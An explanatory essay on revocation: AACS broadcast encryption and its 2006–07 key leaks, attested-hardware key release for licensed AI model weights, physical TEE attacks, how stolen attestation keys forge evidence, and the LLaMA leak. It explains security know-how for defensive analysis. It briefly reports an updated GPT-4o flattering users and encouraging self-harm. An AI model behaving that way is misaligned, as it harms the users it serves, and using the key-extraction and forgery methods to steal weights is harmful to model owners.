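According to AACS LA's *Pre-recorded Video Book* (2019), every player contains 253 secret device keys, which take up about 4 KB. A disc contains the encrypted film, a wrapped key for it, and a Media Key Block. The block is a table of copies of one key, the Media Key, each wrapped for a different group of players. Playing a film takes five steps.

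1. The player finds an entry in the Media Key Block for a group it belongs to, and calculates that group's processing key from its device keys.
2. It uses the processing key to unwrap the Media Key.
3. It feeds the Media Key and the disc's volume ID into a one-way function, which produces the Volume Unique Key. Nobody can practically work backwards from this result to the Media Key.
4. It uses the Volume Unique Key to unwrap the title key.
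5. It decrypts the film with the title key.

The factory writes the volume ID in a form that consumer recorders cannot duplicate, so a bit-by-bit copy on a blank disc will not play.

The title key is the data key, and the other keys are used only to deliver it. The earlier a leaked key is in the chain, the more discs it can decrypt.

| Leaked key | What it opens |
|---|---|
| Title key | One film |
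| Volume Unique Key | Every film on one disc |
| Media Key | Every disc made with that Media Key |
| Processing key | Every disc whose Media Key Block has an entry for it |
| Device keys | Every disc that does not exclude the player |

Someone with a Media Key, a processing key or device keys also needs each disc's volume ID, which a PC drive is supposed to release only to approved software.

To revoke a player, AACS LA issues a new Media Key Block in which no entry works for that player, and factories put the new block on later discs. Schneier's December 2006 blog post *AACS Cracked?* notes that a cracked player can be revoked even if it is kept offline, because the revocation arrives on the disc.

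### Groups that leave out revoked players

Suppose there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) players and AACS LA wants to exclude 100 of them. It could wrap the Media Key separately for each of the other 1,048,476, but at 16 bytes each, the wrapped keys would take up 16.8 MB on every disc. Broadcast encryption is the study of how to do this with less data. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) presents two methods, both of which treat the players as the leaves of a tree that splits in two at every level.

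In the complete subtree method, every node of the tree has its own random key, and each player stores the keys on the path from its leaf to the top. With eight players, player 3 has four keys: its own, one it shares with player 4, one for players 1 to 4, and one for all eight. To revoke player 3, AACS LA has to avoid those four keys, so it wraps the Media Key once for player 4, once for players 1 and 2, and once for players 5 to 8.

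Revoking one player therefore takes one wrapped key per level, which is 3 for eight players and 20 for a million. Revoking 100 takes fewer than 100 × 20, because the paths from the revoked players merge near the top of the tree, and a node with revoked players on both sides needs no wrapped key. Let N be the number of players and r the number revoked. The worst case is when the revoked players are spread evenly. Their paths then run separately for about the lowest log₂(N/r) levels, and each path needs one wrapped key per level. The number of wrapped keys is at most

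r × log₂(N/r) = 100 × log₂(1,048,576 / 100) ≈ 100 × 13.36 = 1,336.

The subset difference method needs fewer wrapped keys because it uses groups of the form "everyone under this node except everyone under that one". Revoking player 3 takes one wrapped key, for "all eight except player 3". Revoking players 1 and 3 takes three, for "players 1 and 2 except 1", "players 3 and 4 except 3", and "all eight except players 1 to 4".

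To find the groups, AACS LA repeatedly picks two revoked players whose lowest shared node has no other revoked player under it. At most two groups cover everyone else under that node. AACS LA then treats the whole node as a single revoked player and picks another pair. Each round lowers the count of revoked players by one, so 100 players take 99 rounds and at most 198 groups. The players outside the last node may need one more group, which gives

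2r − 1 = 2 × 100 − 1 = 199.

The average is lower. Naor and colleagues needed about 1.25 wrapped keys per revocation in simulations with randomly chosen players, and AACS LA's *Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) gives an average of 1.28. At those rates, revoking 100 players takes about 125 to 128 wrapped keys.

But each player now belongs to millions of groups and cannot store a key for every one, so it stores a few secret labels and calculates the keys from them. A one-way function turns a node's label into a key for that node and labels for the two nodes below it, so someone with a label can calculate labels further down the tree but not further up.

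In the tree of eight, player 3 stores the labels of the three nodes next to its path: the one above players 5 to 8, the one above players 1 and 2, and player 4's own. It can use these to calculate the key of any node except its own and those above it. To revoke only player 3, AACS LA encrypts the Media Key under the key of player 3's own node, which every other player can calculate.

A group such as "players 1 to 4 except 3" must also exclude players 5 to 8, so the smaller tree of players 1 to 4 has its own separate labels. Player 3 stores two of those, plus one for the tree of players 3 and 4. It also needs a key for when nobody is revoked, making 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. With 20 levels, the total is

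(20 + 19 + … + 1) + 1 = 210 + 1 = 211.

| Method, with 100 of 2²⁰ players revoked | Wrapped keys on each disc | Size at 16 bytes each | Keys stored in each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrapped key per player | 1,048,476 | 16.8 MB | 1 |
| Complete subtree | about 1,336 at most | 21 KB | 21 |
| Subset difference | 199 at most | 3.2 KB | 211 |

The sizes leave out the few bytes that identify each group. For DVD Audio discs, which reserved 3 MB for this data, Naor and colleagues estimated that subset difference could revoke up to 250,000 players, compared with about 10,000 under the method then in use. They also showed that revoked players cannot recover the key, even if they pool everything they have, as long as the underlying ciphers are secure. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar (2012), in *Complete tree subset difference broadcast encryption scheme and its analysis*, called subset difference the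 most popular broadcast encryption scheme.

AACS uses a variant of subset difference with room for about two billion players. *AACS* (2007), a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reported that every disc then on sale seemed to list the same 512 processing keys. A reader suggested in a comment that this is because AACS divides its 31-level tree into 512 smaller trees of 22 levels. A player then stores 22 + 21 + … + 1 = 253 keys, which matches the specification, instead of the 497 that the full tree would require. But every disc needs at least 512 wrapped keys, or 8 KB, even when no player is revoked.

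### The leaks of 2006 and 2007

The attackers took keys from player software, which has to have them in a PC's memory to play a film, without breaking the tree scheme. In December 2006 a hacker called muslix64 found a way to locate the title keys of individual films. Websites soon began sharing these keys, but Princeton CITP noted that someone with a copy of each disc had to extract its key first.

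In mid-February 2007 a hacker called Arnezami published a processing key. Since all discs used the same 512 processing keys, this one opened every disc on sale. The key also narrowed the source of the leak to about 0.2% of possible players. Princeton CITP argued that AACS LA could have used different processing keys on different discs, which would have forced Arnezami to extract and publish many keys, revealing more about which player he had.

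On February 24, Slashdot's *AACS Device Key Found* (2007) reported that a member of the Doom9 forum had found a device key in WinDVD. This was more serious because a player's device keys can produce processing keys for discs that do not yet exist.

On April 6 Corel, which owned WinDVD, released an update with new keys that were better hidden. AACS LA announced that it had expired the old keys and that customers could get new ones through an online update. A news report, *HD DVD Blu-ray protection in question after attacks*, said that HD DVDs issued after April 23 would not play on the old software. But Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (May 18, 2007) said that the first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due on May 22. The later date seems more reliable, since the post also reported that the old keys no longer worked on copies of those discs that customers had obtained early.

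By then the new discs could already be copied. On May 17 SlySoft, an Antigua-based company that sold software for copying protected discs, updated its program to handle them. *Latest AACS key cracked a week before release* (Markowitz, 2007) relayed a report that someone had tested the update on preview copies of the *Matrix* films. SlySoft had apparently extracted keys from a different player and kept them secret until AACS LA revoked the publicly known ones. On May 31, nine days after the discs' release date, *Latest AACS Processing Key released* (HITB, 2007) reported that a processing key for the new Media Key Block was public.

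AACS LA took almost three months to exclude the leaked WinDVD key from new discs, and SlySoft had a replacement key five days before those discs went on sale. Part of the delay came from AACS LA's contracts, which required it to give manufacturers 90 days' notice before revoking their keys. Princeton CITP thought AACS LA might renegotiate the notice period, but that making and shipping discs would still take several weeks.

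While AACS LA is revoking one key, attackers can prepare the next. If they have keys from four players and release each one only after AACS LA has revoked the previous one, a 90-day cycle gives them about a year of access. Every disc sold during that year can be decrypted permanently.

In April, Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) argued that the outcome depended on how quickly attackers could extract keys from each new version. If they needed only a few weeks, AACS LA would be nearly as well off leaving the old keys valid. This may be slightly too harsh, because a studio that earns much of a film's revenue soon after its release could still benefit from a few weeks without copying, although the studios did not get even that in May 2007.

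### Why the older discs stayed open

Suppose a factory presses a disc in January, AACS LA revokes a player in May, and the factory presses another disc in June. The June disc has a Media Key Block that excludes the player, but AACS LA cannot change the block on the January disc, which still has an entry that the player's device keys can open. Anyone who saved those keys can still use them with the January disc, just as a former holder can use an old LUKS header with an old passphrase.

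Reissuing the January film with the new block may not protect even the new copies. The specification allows a factory to use the same title key for every pressing of a film. If the factory does this, someone who extracted the title key from a January copy can decrypt a June copy without using the Media Key Block, which is the same weakness that re-wrapping has. The specification also requires players to discard title keys when the customer removes the disc, but a hacker's software can ignore that rule.

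AACS can affect older discs, but only on equipment that follows its rules. A PC drive stores the latest list of revoked player programs it has read. Once a customer inserts a new disc, the drive can reject old software, even for discs the customer bought earlier. This is probably why Corel told customers that they needed the update for their existing discs as well as new ones, in a notice that jmac698 (2007) copied to the Doom9 forum in *WinDVD new keys*.

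Players also store a list of revoked films, which arrives on new discs. The list lets AACS LA block a pirated disc that has a valid certificate, even if the disc has already been sold. But a modified player can ignore this list, and a modified drive can ignore the list of revoked programs. Commenters on Princeton CITP's April post were already discussing an attack that obtained the volume ID from the Xbox 360's HD DVD drive without the drive's usual check.

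### The cost of revoking shared keys

The specification allows manufacturers to give each player its own device keys or to use the same set in many players. A PC program is easiest to distribute if every copy is identical, including the keys. If one customer extracts those keys, AACS LA cannot revoke them without also revoking every other customer's copy.

AACS LA avoided cutting off paying WinDVD customers by having Corel distribute new keys before revoking the old ones. New keys alone would not have helped for long, because attackers could have extracted them the same way. Princeton CITP explained that the developers had to spend months restructuring the software so that attackers would have to start their analysis again. Studios reportedly postponed some discs while they waited. The digital-rights group EFF quoted a journalist who called software revocation "a blunt instrument", since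 it affected every user of WinDVD and PowerDVD, whether or not they had copied a film.

If a manufacturer's players occupy neighbouring leaves of the tree, one wrapped key can exclude them all, so revoking them takes little disc space. But thousands of customers are then left with players that do not work with new discs, and a standalone player may be harder to update than a PC program.

Individual keys avoid this problem if only one machine's keys leak. As a reader pointed out under Princeton CITP's May post, they are less useful if every machine of that model has the same flaw, because an attacker can buy another one and extract its keys the same way. AACS LA would then have to keep revoking single machines or revoke the whole model.

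AACS LA also has to find out which player's keys leaked. It can do this by testing the copying software on specially made discs. If a disc works for only half of the suspected players, the result shows which half contains the leaked keys. Halving the group 20 times is enough to find one player in a million, as long as players do not share keys and the software does not detect the test.

### Shipping successive versions of a model

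AACS was designed for films, so applying these results to model weights is an inference. Suppose a company ships version 1 of a model to its customers in January and version 2 in July, and one customer leaves in April. The company can exclude that customer from version 2, as AACS LA excludes a player from later discs, but the customer can still decrypt version 1.

The company does not need a tree to do this. At 40 bytes each, wrapped keys for the 299 remaining customers take up about 12 KB. Keys for a million customers would take up 40 MB, less than a thousandth of a 64 GB file. Subset difference would be more useful for sending small updates, such as adapters of a few megabytes, to millions of phones or cars.

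Excluding a departed customer from later versions is a real penalty if the company releases a much better model every few months, and the threat of it may persuade customers to keep to their contracts. Exclusion achieves very little if version 1 is good enough for the customer's purposes or the company never makes a version 2.

The departed customer could also get version 2 from someone else. In 2007 attackers needed only one unrevoked player with badly hidden keys, and here the departed customer would need only one of 299 customers to pass on the data key or the decrypted weights. Since all 299 have the same data key, nobody could tell from a leaked copy who had leaked it. AACS can help with this by using sequence keys, which make different players calculate different variants of the Media Key, but as of February 2007 Princeton CITP had not seen any disc that used them.

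A company that uses a tree should also plan for customers who come back. Naor and colleagues point out that a revoked user can save encrypted messages, register again later and open them with the new keys. Similarly, a customer could download versions 2 and 3 while excluded, rejoin for version 4 and decrypt all three. Naor and colleagues solve this by treating every unassigned leaf as revoked, so that new keys do not open old files. If the company assigns leaves in order, this adds at most 20 revocations to each version in a tree of a million leaves.

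## Weight Custody Manifest: keys released only to attested hardware

The hackers who broke AACS took keys from the memory of PCs they owned. A customer that runs a licensed model on its own servers can copy the weights from memory in the same way, because inference needs them in plaintext. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard, aims to prevent this. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside protected hardware, released a developer preview of it in September 2026. Under WCM, a customer's server receives the data key only after its hardware proves that the server is running software the model's owner approved. The server must then keep renewing its permission to use the key.

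Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes two groups that might want this: companies that have fine-tuned open models on their own data, and AI labs whose customers insist on running valuable models on infrastructure the customers control, such as a cloud in their own country. Once the weights are there, the owner has a contract but no technical way to enforce it.

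Companies also sell this kind of hardware as protection for the customer. The Canadian company Cohere claims that its Model Vault service keeps customers' data private from Cohere and from cloud providers (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). WCM uses similar hardware to hide the weights from the customer.

### Memory that the operator cannot read

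On an ordinary server, an administrator can read any program's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory is meant to be unreadable to the machine's operator. The processor typically encrypts that memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the operating system should be able to read only ciphertext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the hardware also turns off debugging features such as breakpoints, which would let an operator watch the program run.

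Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. A virtual machine is more convenient because existing inference software can run in it with few changes. But the protected area then includes an entire operating system, and a flaw anywhere in it could expose the weights.

Large models usually run on GPUs, which have their own memory, so the GPUs need protection too. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has its own TEE. In one arrangement, the CPU's protected area decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them, and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them into its private memory. In another, only the GPU can get the key, and the CPU passes along data it cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe attaching a GPU without a TEE to the CPU's protected area, but they warn that this approach is not airtight. The weights travel between the CPU and GPU unencrypted.

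The paper leaves out the connections between GPUs. An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, so a 64 GB model may fit on one, but a 2 TB model needs at least 25. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component in such systems that can access plaintext weights, prompts or intermediate results to be inside the protected boundary.

### Proving which software is running

The owner cannot inspect a server in a customer's building, so it relies on attestation, in which the hardware provides signed evidence of what it is and what software it is running. When the protected area starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded. This hash, called a measurement, changes if even one byte of the software changes. The hardware signs the measurement with a private attestation key, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the matching public key belongs to a genuine processor.

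A measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, points out that attestation does not disable an application's approved export function. The CryptoTensors library, for example, can save a loaded model as an unencrypted file. If the owner approved a serving program that let customers call this function, customers could copy the weights without attacking the hardware.

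Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that all parties be able to read the source code of the program that handles the weights. The parties also need to know that the program on the server matches that source. One way to check is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says that two independent builds of its WCM software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak data.

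### From a challenge to a sealed key

Suppose a company licenses a 64 GB model to a hospital that will run it on its own servers. The company encrypts the weights under a data key, K, and prepares a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the required hardware evidence. Both the company and the custodian, which operates the key broker, sign the manifest. The hospital can download the encrypted weights in advance.

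When the hospital starts its server, the exchange goes roughly as follows.

1. The serving program, running in a TEE, asks the broker for a challenge, which is a random value that the broker will accept only once.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of transport keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
3. The CPU signs evidence that ties together the challenge, the program's measurement and the public transport key. If the manifest requires it, the GPU supplies evidence too.
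4. The broker checks the signatures, the manufacturers' certificates and whether anyone has revoked them. It also checks that the evidence answers this challenge and that the manifest lists the measurement.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts K under the public transport key and sends the result.
6. The program recovers K with its private transport key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

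The challenge stops the hospital from reusing evidence that it recorded before it changed the software. The transport key stops an unprotected machine from obtaining K by forwarding evidence from a genuine one, because only the genuine machine can decrypt the copy of K sent in reply.

The broker also keeps its own record of which manifest to accept, so a customer cannot get around new rules by sending an old manifest, as they could with an old CryptoTensors header. According to Siddique, valid signatures alone do not give a customer's WCM manifest authority. If the company removes a flawed version of the serving software from the manifest and has the broker accept only the new manifest, a server running the flawed version will no longer get a key.

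The same check can cut off a customer who has done nothing wrong. An ordinary security update changes the measurement, so if the hospital installs one before the company has approved it, the server will not get a key the next time it starts.

### Similar designs from NVIDIA and Anthropic

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes nearly the same exchange. A verifier sends a fresh random value, the protected virtual machine returns CPU and GPU evidence tied to that value, and a key broker releases the model key if the verifier approves. The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, revoked certificates and GPUs in an unapproved state. NVIDIA separates the verifier from the broker, which also confirms the requester's identity.

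In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program sends a key service its attestation and a temporary public key. The service verifies the attestation and returns K encrypted under that public key. If the weights file comes with a wrapped copy of K, the program sends that too, and the service unwraps it first.

They consider three places for the key service:

- **The owner's account with a cloud provider.** This is the most convenient option, and some cloud services can already check attestation. But an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights.
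- **A machine that the owner runs.** This removes the risk from the cloud account, but the owner has to build a secure key service, check attestation correctly and protect a connection over an outside network.
- **The same TEE as the model.** The service can generate K there and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's recommendations for the most dangerous models as effectively requiring this option, although it is difficult to build.

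Keeping K inside the TEE makes theft harder, but it could also make revocation harder. If the key service and the model are both in the hospital's server room, the company has no outside broker to refuse the next request. It would have to build an expiry date or a required check-in into the protected program. Similarly, a customer could disconnect a broker on its own premises before the company's instruction to revoke arrives.

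For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This gives an attacker less time to make unauthorised requests. But under WCM, servers have to renew their permission regularly, so some service has to stay online. An owner could probably still keep the key service offline most of the time by running a small renewal service that never holds K and connecting the key service only when a server starts.

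### Stopping a server that already has the key

Refusing to release K affects only a server that has to request it, which is why the AWS server in the earlier example ran for four more days. WCM therefore makes each authorization expire. Siddique writes that the serving program must renew its authorization within a set period or stop serving and wipe its key.

Such a time-limited authorization is often called a lease. Suppose the broker grants the hospital's server a 24-hour lease at 09:00 on Monday, and the company revokes the hospital's access at 10:00. The broker will refuse to renew the lease, but the current one is valid until 09:00 on Tuesday, so the hospital can keep using the model for another 23 hours unless something stops the server earlier.

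At 43 tokens per second, the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for a model with 32 billion weights, a single stream of text would reach about 3.6 million tokens in that time. A server handling many requests at once would produce far more. One more day hardly matters if the hospital's three-year contract has simply ended, but it matters much more if the company has learned that someone is using the model to break into other organisations' computers.

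The company can also send the server a message telling it to stop immediately, but the hospital controls the network and can block it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges that the operator of the machines can block the network, delete the workload or refuse to run it. The hospital can therefore always turn the model off, but the company can rely only on the expiry that the protected program enforces.

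The program also needs a clock that the hospital cannot change. If it relies on the server's ordinary clock, an administrator could keep setting the time back to Monday morning so the lease never expires. Siddique tells deployment teams to connect the renewal rules to a suitable time source and to the part of the program that answers requests.

Siddique warns that a Python program's change of state does not prove that a production server has erased the key K from memory, because copies may remain elsewhere. The program must also discard the plaintext weights in memory, or it could keep running without K. According to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, any temporary readable files stay inside the protected virtual machine, which cleans them up at shutdown.

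If all of this works, the hospital is left with an encrypted file it cannot open. LUKS, CryptoTensors and AACS cannot lock out a party that has saved the data key. Under WCM, the hospital could use K but should never have had a chance to save it, so the owner can disable even a copy already on the hospital's disk.

### How long a lease should be

A server that renews its lease only as it expires will stop if the broker is unavailable at that moment, so renewing early is safer. Let L be the length of the lease and r the time between renewals. In the worst case, the broker fails just before a renewal and the server has L − r left on its lease, so it can keep running through any outage shorter than that.

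The owner can also configure servers to stop as soon as the broker explicitly refuses to renew a lease. A connected server then stops within r of the revocation. But if the customer blocks the connection, the server cannot distinguish this from an outage and keeps running until its lease ends, which can take up to L.

| Lease | Renewal | Outage the server survives | Connected server stops within | Blocked server stops within |
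|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | every 15 minutes | at least 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | every 6 hours | at least 18 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | every day | at least 6 days | 1 day | 7 days |

Renewing more often makes a cooperative customer's server stop sooner without making it more vulnerable to outages. With a 24-hour lease renewed every five minutes, a connected server would stop within five minutes of revocation and still survive an outage of nearly 24 hours. If a customer blocks the connection, only a shorter lease would make the server stop sooner, but it would also shorten the broker outage that every honest customer's server could survive.

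Suppose a broker serves 300 customers with 24-hour leases that renew every six hours, and it fails for 30 hours. When the failure begins, each server has between 18 and 24 hours left on its lease. All 300 customers therefore lose the model for 6 to 12 hours, although the owner did not intend to revoke anyone's access. An attacker who keeps the broker offline for long enough can cause the same outage.

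Running several brokers in different places makes an outage less likely, but every broker that can release K is another place someone might steal it from. This is another reason to separate renewal from key release, since extra renewal services would not need K.

In some settings, no outage is acceptable. DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, advises operators of AI in medical scanners to repeat attestation regularly but define a safe fallback, so that a failed check does not abruptly shut the system down with a patient in the machine. The fallback could be a simpler model that the owner does not mind losing. If the fallback were instead a few more days of access to the same model, a revoked customer could get those days by disconnecting from the network.

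### What OPAQUE has tested

The preview comes with a public suite of 91 conformance checks, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. The checks cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release the key, its handling at runtime, and records of models derived from other models. Siddique reports that WCM's reference software passed all 91.

The checks use synthetic evidence, which comes from software instead of real hardware, and they don't cryptographically verify GPU evidence. Help Net Security explains that passing them confirms that the code's logic works as written. Siddique describes the run as a self-test rather than independent certification.

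He also ran a small public example using version 0.28.2 of the software. The broker released a placeholder key when the serving program reported a measurement listed in the manifest, and refused when it reported an unlisted one. The example loads no model weights and uses no TEE, and Help Net Security notes that the broker and the workload run in the same ordinary Python process. The example therefore shows that the broker follows the list, but not that the hospital would be unable to read K.

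OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the parts work together, but it comes from the vendor, and a successful exchange does not show that the hardware would withstand an attack. Help Net Security points out that confirming the hardware requires a separate test on the machine the owner plans to use. An owner who cares about revocation should also cut that machine off from the broker and check that it stops on time.

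### Physical attacks on the hardware

A hospital that keeps a server in its own building has physical access to the hardware. In autumn 2025, three academic papers showed that such access is enough to defeat the protection on widely used processors. All three attacks target the connection between the processor and its memory chips.

*WireTap*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that passed Intel's checks for trustworthiness. *Battering RAM*, by researchers at KU Leuven and their colleagues, got around both Intel's and AMD's protection with a circuit board that cost about $50. *TEE.fail*, by a team that included some of *WireTap*'s researchers, extended the attacks to newer servers with DDR5 memory. It also showed that an attacker with stolen attestation keys could run AI workloads without protection while making them appear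 to have NVIDIA's GPU protection.

| Attack | Result | Access | Cost of equipment | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Extracted an attestation key from Intel SGX on a server with DDR4 memory | Physical access and control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Intel: physical attacks are out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Read and changed memory protected by Intel SGX, and defeated attestation on AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Physical access and control of the server's software | About $50 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
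| TEE.fail | Extracted keys from memory protected by Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including Intel attestation keys, with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise says its design does not protect against physical attacks. It also excludes side channels (indirect clues such as timing or power use) and a compromised administrator of the key-release service.

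The vendors' position is reasonable for a large cloud data centre, where customers cannot enter the building and the provider can watch its staff. It is much less reasonable when the customer owns the building. In its reference architecture, NVIDIA claims that a model provider "retains exclusive control" of weights on a customer's premises. Given what NVIDIA's threat model excludes, this can hold only if the customer does not attack its own server. OPAQUE is more cautious. According to Help Net Security, it points to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

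The $1,000 of equipment these attacks need would not deter someone trying to steal a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The attacks still require skill and a willingness to break the law or a contract, which most hospitals do not have. WCM therefore gives an owner real control over a customer who might keep using a model after the contract ends but would not take a server apart, and much less control over a well-resourced thief with a server and time to work on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's study calls for TEEs that resist physical attacks for the models most in need of protection, but the processors in these three papers did not resist them.

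### Why forged evidence looks genuine

An attacker who reads protected memory might find K or the weights. Stealing an attestation key can be worse, because it lets the attacker obtain keys for models that have never run on the compromised machine.

Let a be a processor's private attestation key and A its public counterpart, which the manufacturer has certified. In a normal exchange, the evidence is

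E = (measurement, challenge, public transport key),

and the processor sends E with the signature s = Sign(a, E). The broker uses A to check that s is a valid signature on E, and then checks the contents of E.

An attacker who has extracted the signing key a can obtain K without using a TEE. On an ordinary computer, they write E with the approved measurement listed in the manifest, the broker's fresh challenge, and their own public transport key, then sign it with a. The signature is valid because a is genuine, so the broker encrypts K under the attacker's transport key, and the attacker decrypts it.

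Fresh challenges or stricter measurements do not help, because an attacker who has the signing key can sign whatever the broker requires. According to Help Net Security, a valid signature does not show whether it was made with an authorised key or one that an attacker extracted from the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore list the secrecy of the hardware's signing key among the things the service provider has to guarantee.

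Checks that do not depend on the attestation key can still limit the damage. If the broker requires each customer to prove its identity, as NVIDIA's does, a thief also needs a customer's credentials. An owner could accept only known processors in buildings it trusts, so that a key extracted from a second-hand server would not work. Neither check stops a licensed customer that has extracted the key from its own approved machine.

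A lease does not help against forged evidence either. The rule that the program must stop and wipe K applies to approved software in a TEE, which an attacker's ordinary computer does not run.

### Revoking hardware certificates

If a manufacturer learns that someone has extracted an attestation key, it can revoke that key's certificate. Brokers that download the updated revocation list will then reject evidence signed with the key. This stops new releases of K to the attacker, but it also stops renewals for any honest workload on the same processor.

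Someone has to discover the theft first. Forged evidence passes the broker's checks, so its log may show only a normal release to an approved machine. An owner might become suspicious if the same processor seemed to be running in two places or requested keys for models its operator had not licensed. But a hospital that forged a single request for a model it had licensed would probably not arouse suspicion.

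If a flaw is in the firmware, the manufacturer can repair it with an update, and brokers can then require evidence from the new version. An update does not help when the weakness lies in how the processor encrypts its memory, because an attacker can extract the new key in the same way or buy another processor of the same type. Revoking certificates one at a time then leads to the same contest with attackers that AACS LA lost in 2007.

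Manufacturers could revoke a whole family of processors, or an owner could tell its broker to reject them. Either step would stop attackers from using any key from that family, but it would also cut off every honest customer with the same hardware. If most of the owner's 300 customers had bought servers with those processors, their leases would run out within a day and they would have to wait for new machines.

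Revoking a certificate doesn't invalidate a data key that the broker has already released, so the owner also has to re-encrypt the stored weights. Neither step recovers weights that an attacker has already downloaded.

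## The LLaMA leak and weights that need a key to work

Attested hardware aims to let customers use weights they can never read. In February 2023, by contrast, Meta sent readable LLaMA weights to researchers it had approved, and about a week later anyone could download them.

### From approved researchers to a public torrent

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explained that many researchers could not study large models because they lacked the computing resources. Meta would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories, under a licence that allowed only noncommercial use. It sent approved applicants a personal link to download all four models, about 235 GB in total.

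On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the files on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly across the internet.

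According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, no major technology company had lost control of a proprietary AI model in this way before. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

People were soon running the models on their own equipment. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article about the aftermath, reports that one user ran the largest model on a single Nvidia A100 GPU and that the computer scientist Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro. A software engineer, Alfredo Ortega, turned the same version into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. He said he had downloaded the model legitimately, so Meta's approval process might not have prevented that misuse even without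 a leak.

### The closed link and the takedown notices

The leaker had accidentally included their personal download link in the torrent, and the link still worked. The torrent also contained a script that used the link to fetch the weights from Meta. A developer found the script and published it on GitHub as llama-dl. One run downloaded all four models in 98 minutes.

Meta shut off the link a couple of hours after llama-dl appeared. The developer then copied the files to another cloud service and had the script working again about 75 minutes later. Meta had revoked the leaker's access to its servers, but by then anyone could get the model without them.

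On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub in a copyright notice to remove llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories (the original and the copies other users had made). They offered a way to download the weights but did not contain them. Removing the repositories made LLaMA harder to find but left the torrent untouched.

The removal did not last either. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material. GitHub restored it, and Meta does not appear to have taken further legal action. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site restores content 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice unless the copyright owner has gone to court. An owner who is unwilling to sue can therefore expect a contested takedown to last only a few weeks.

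In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models can help research and competition, but argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how little it had done to prevent this. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what technical safeguards it had used. They also asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through an online service or in a restricted environment that Meta provided. Either arrangement would have left Meta able to withdraw some access.

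### Why there was no access left to withdraw

If Meta had identified the leaker on 4 March and removed them from its list of approved researchers, the leaker could no longer have requested files from Meta. But the leaker and everyone who had downloaded the torrent already had the plaintext weights, so they didn't need to request anything.

Encrypting the download would not have prevented the leak, because the leaker could have posted the decrypted files or the data key. It would have protected LLaMA from someone who intercepted the download, but the leak probably came from someone Meta had approved or someone using that person's link.

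Weights that a developer publishes on purpose are just as hard to recall. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore an earlier version because people used GPT-4o through its servers. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had released the weights openly and people were downloading them from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues note that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, but they know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have.

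Copying a model through its outputs differs from leaking its weights, although people may describe either as stealing a model. In distillation, someone sends many prompts to a model and trains another model to imitate the answers. They never need the data key, the encrypted file or the original weights, so changing keys does not stop them. The owner can close their accounts to stop them from collecting new answers, but this does not affect a model they have already trained. The imitation has its own weights and may be worse than the original, whereas a leaked file contains the original weights. A count of weight leaks should therefore include only cases where the original files got out, not distilled models or deliberate open releases.

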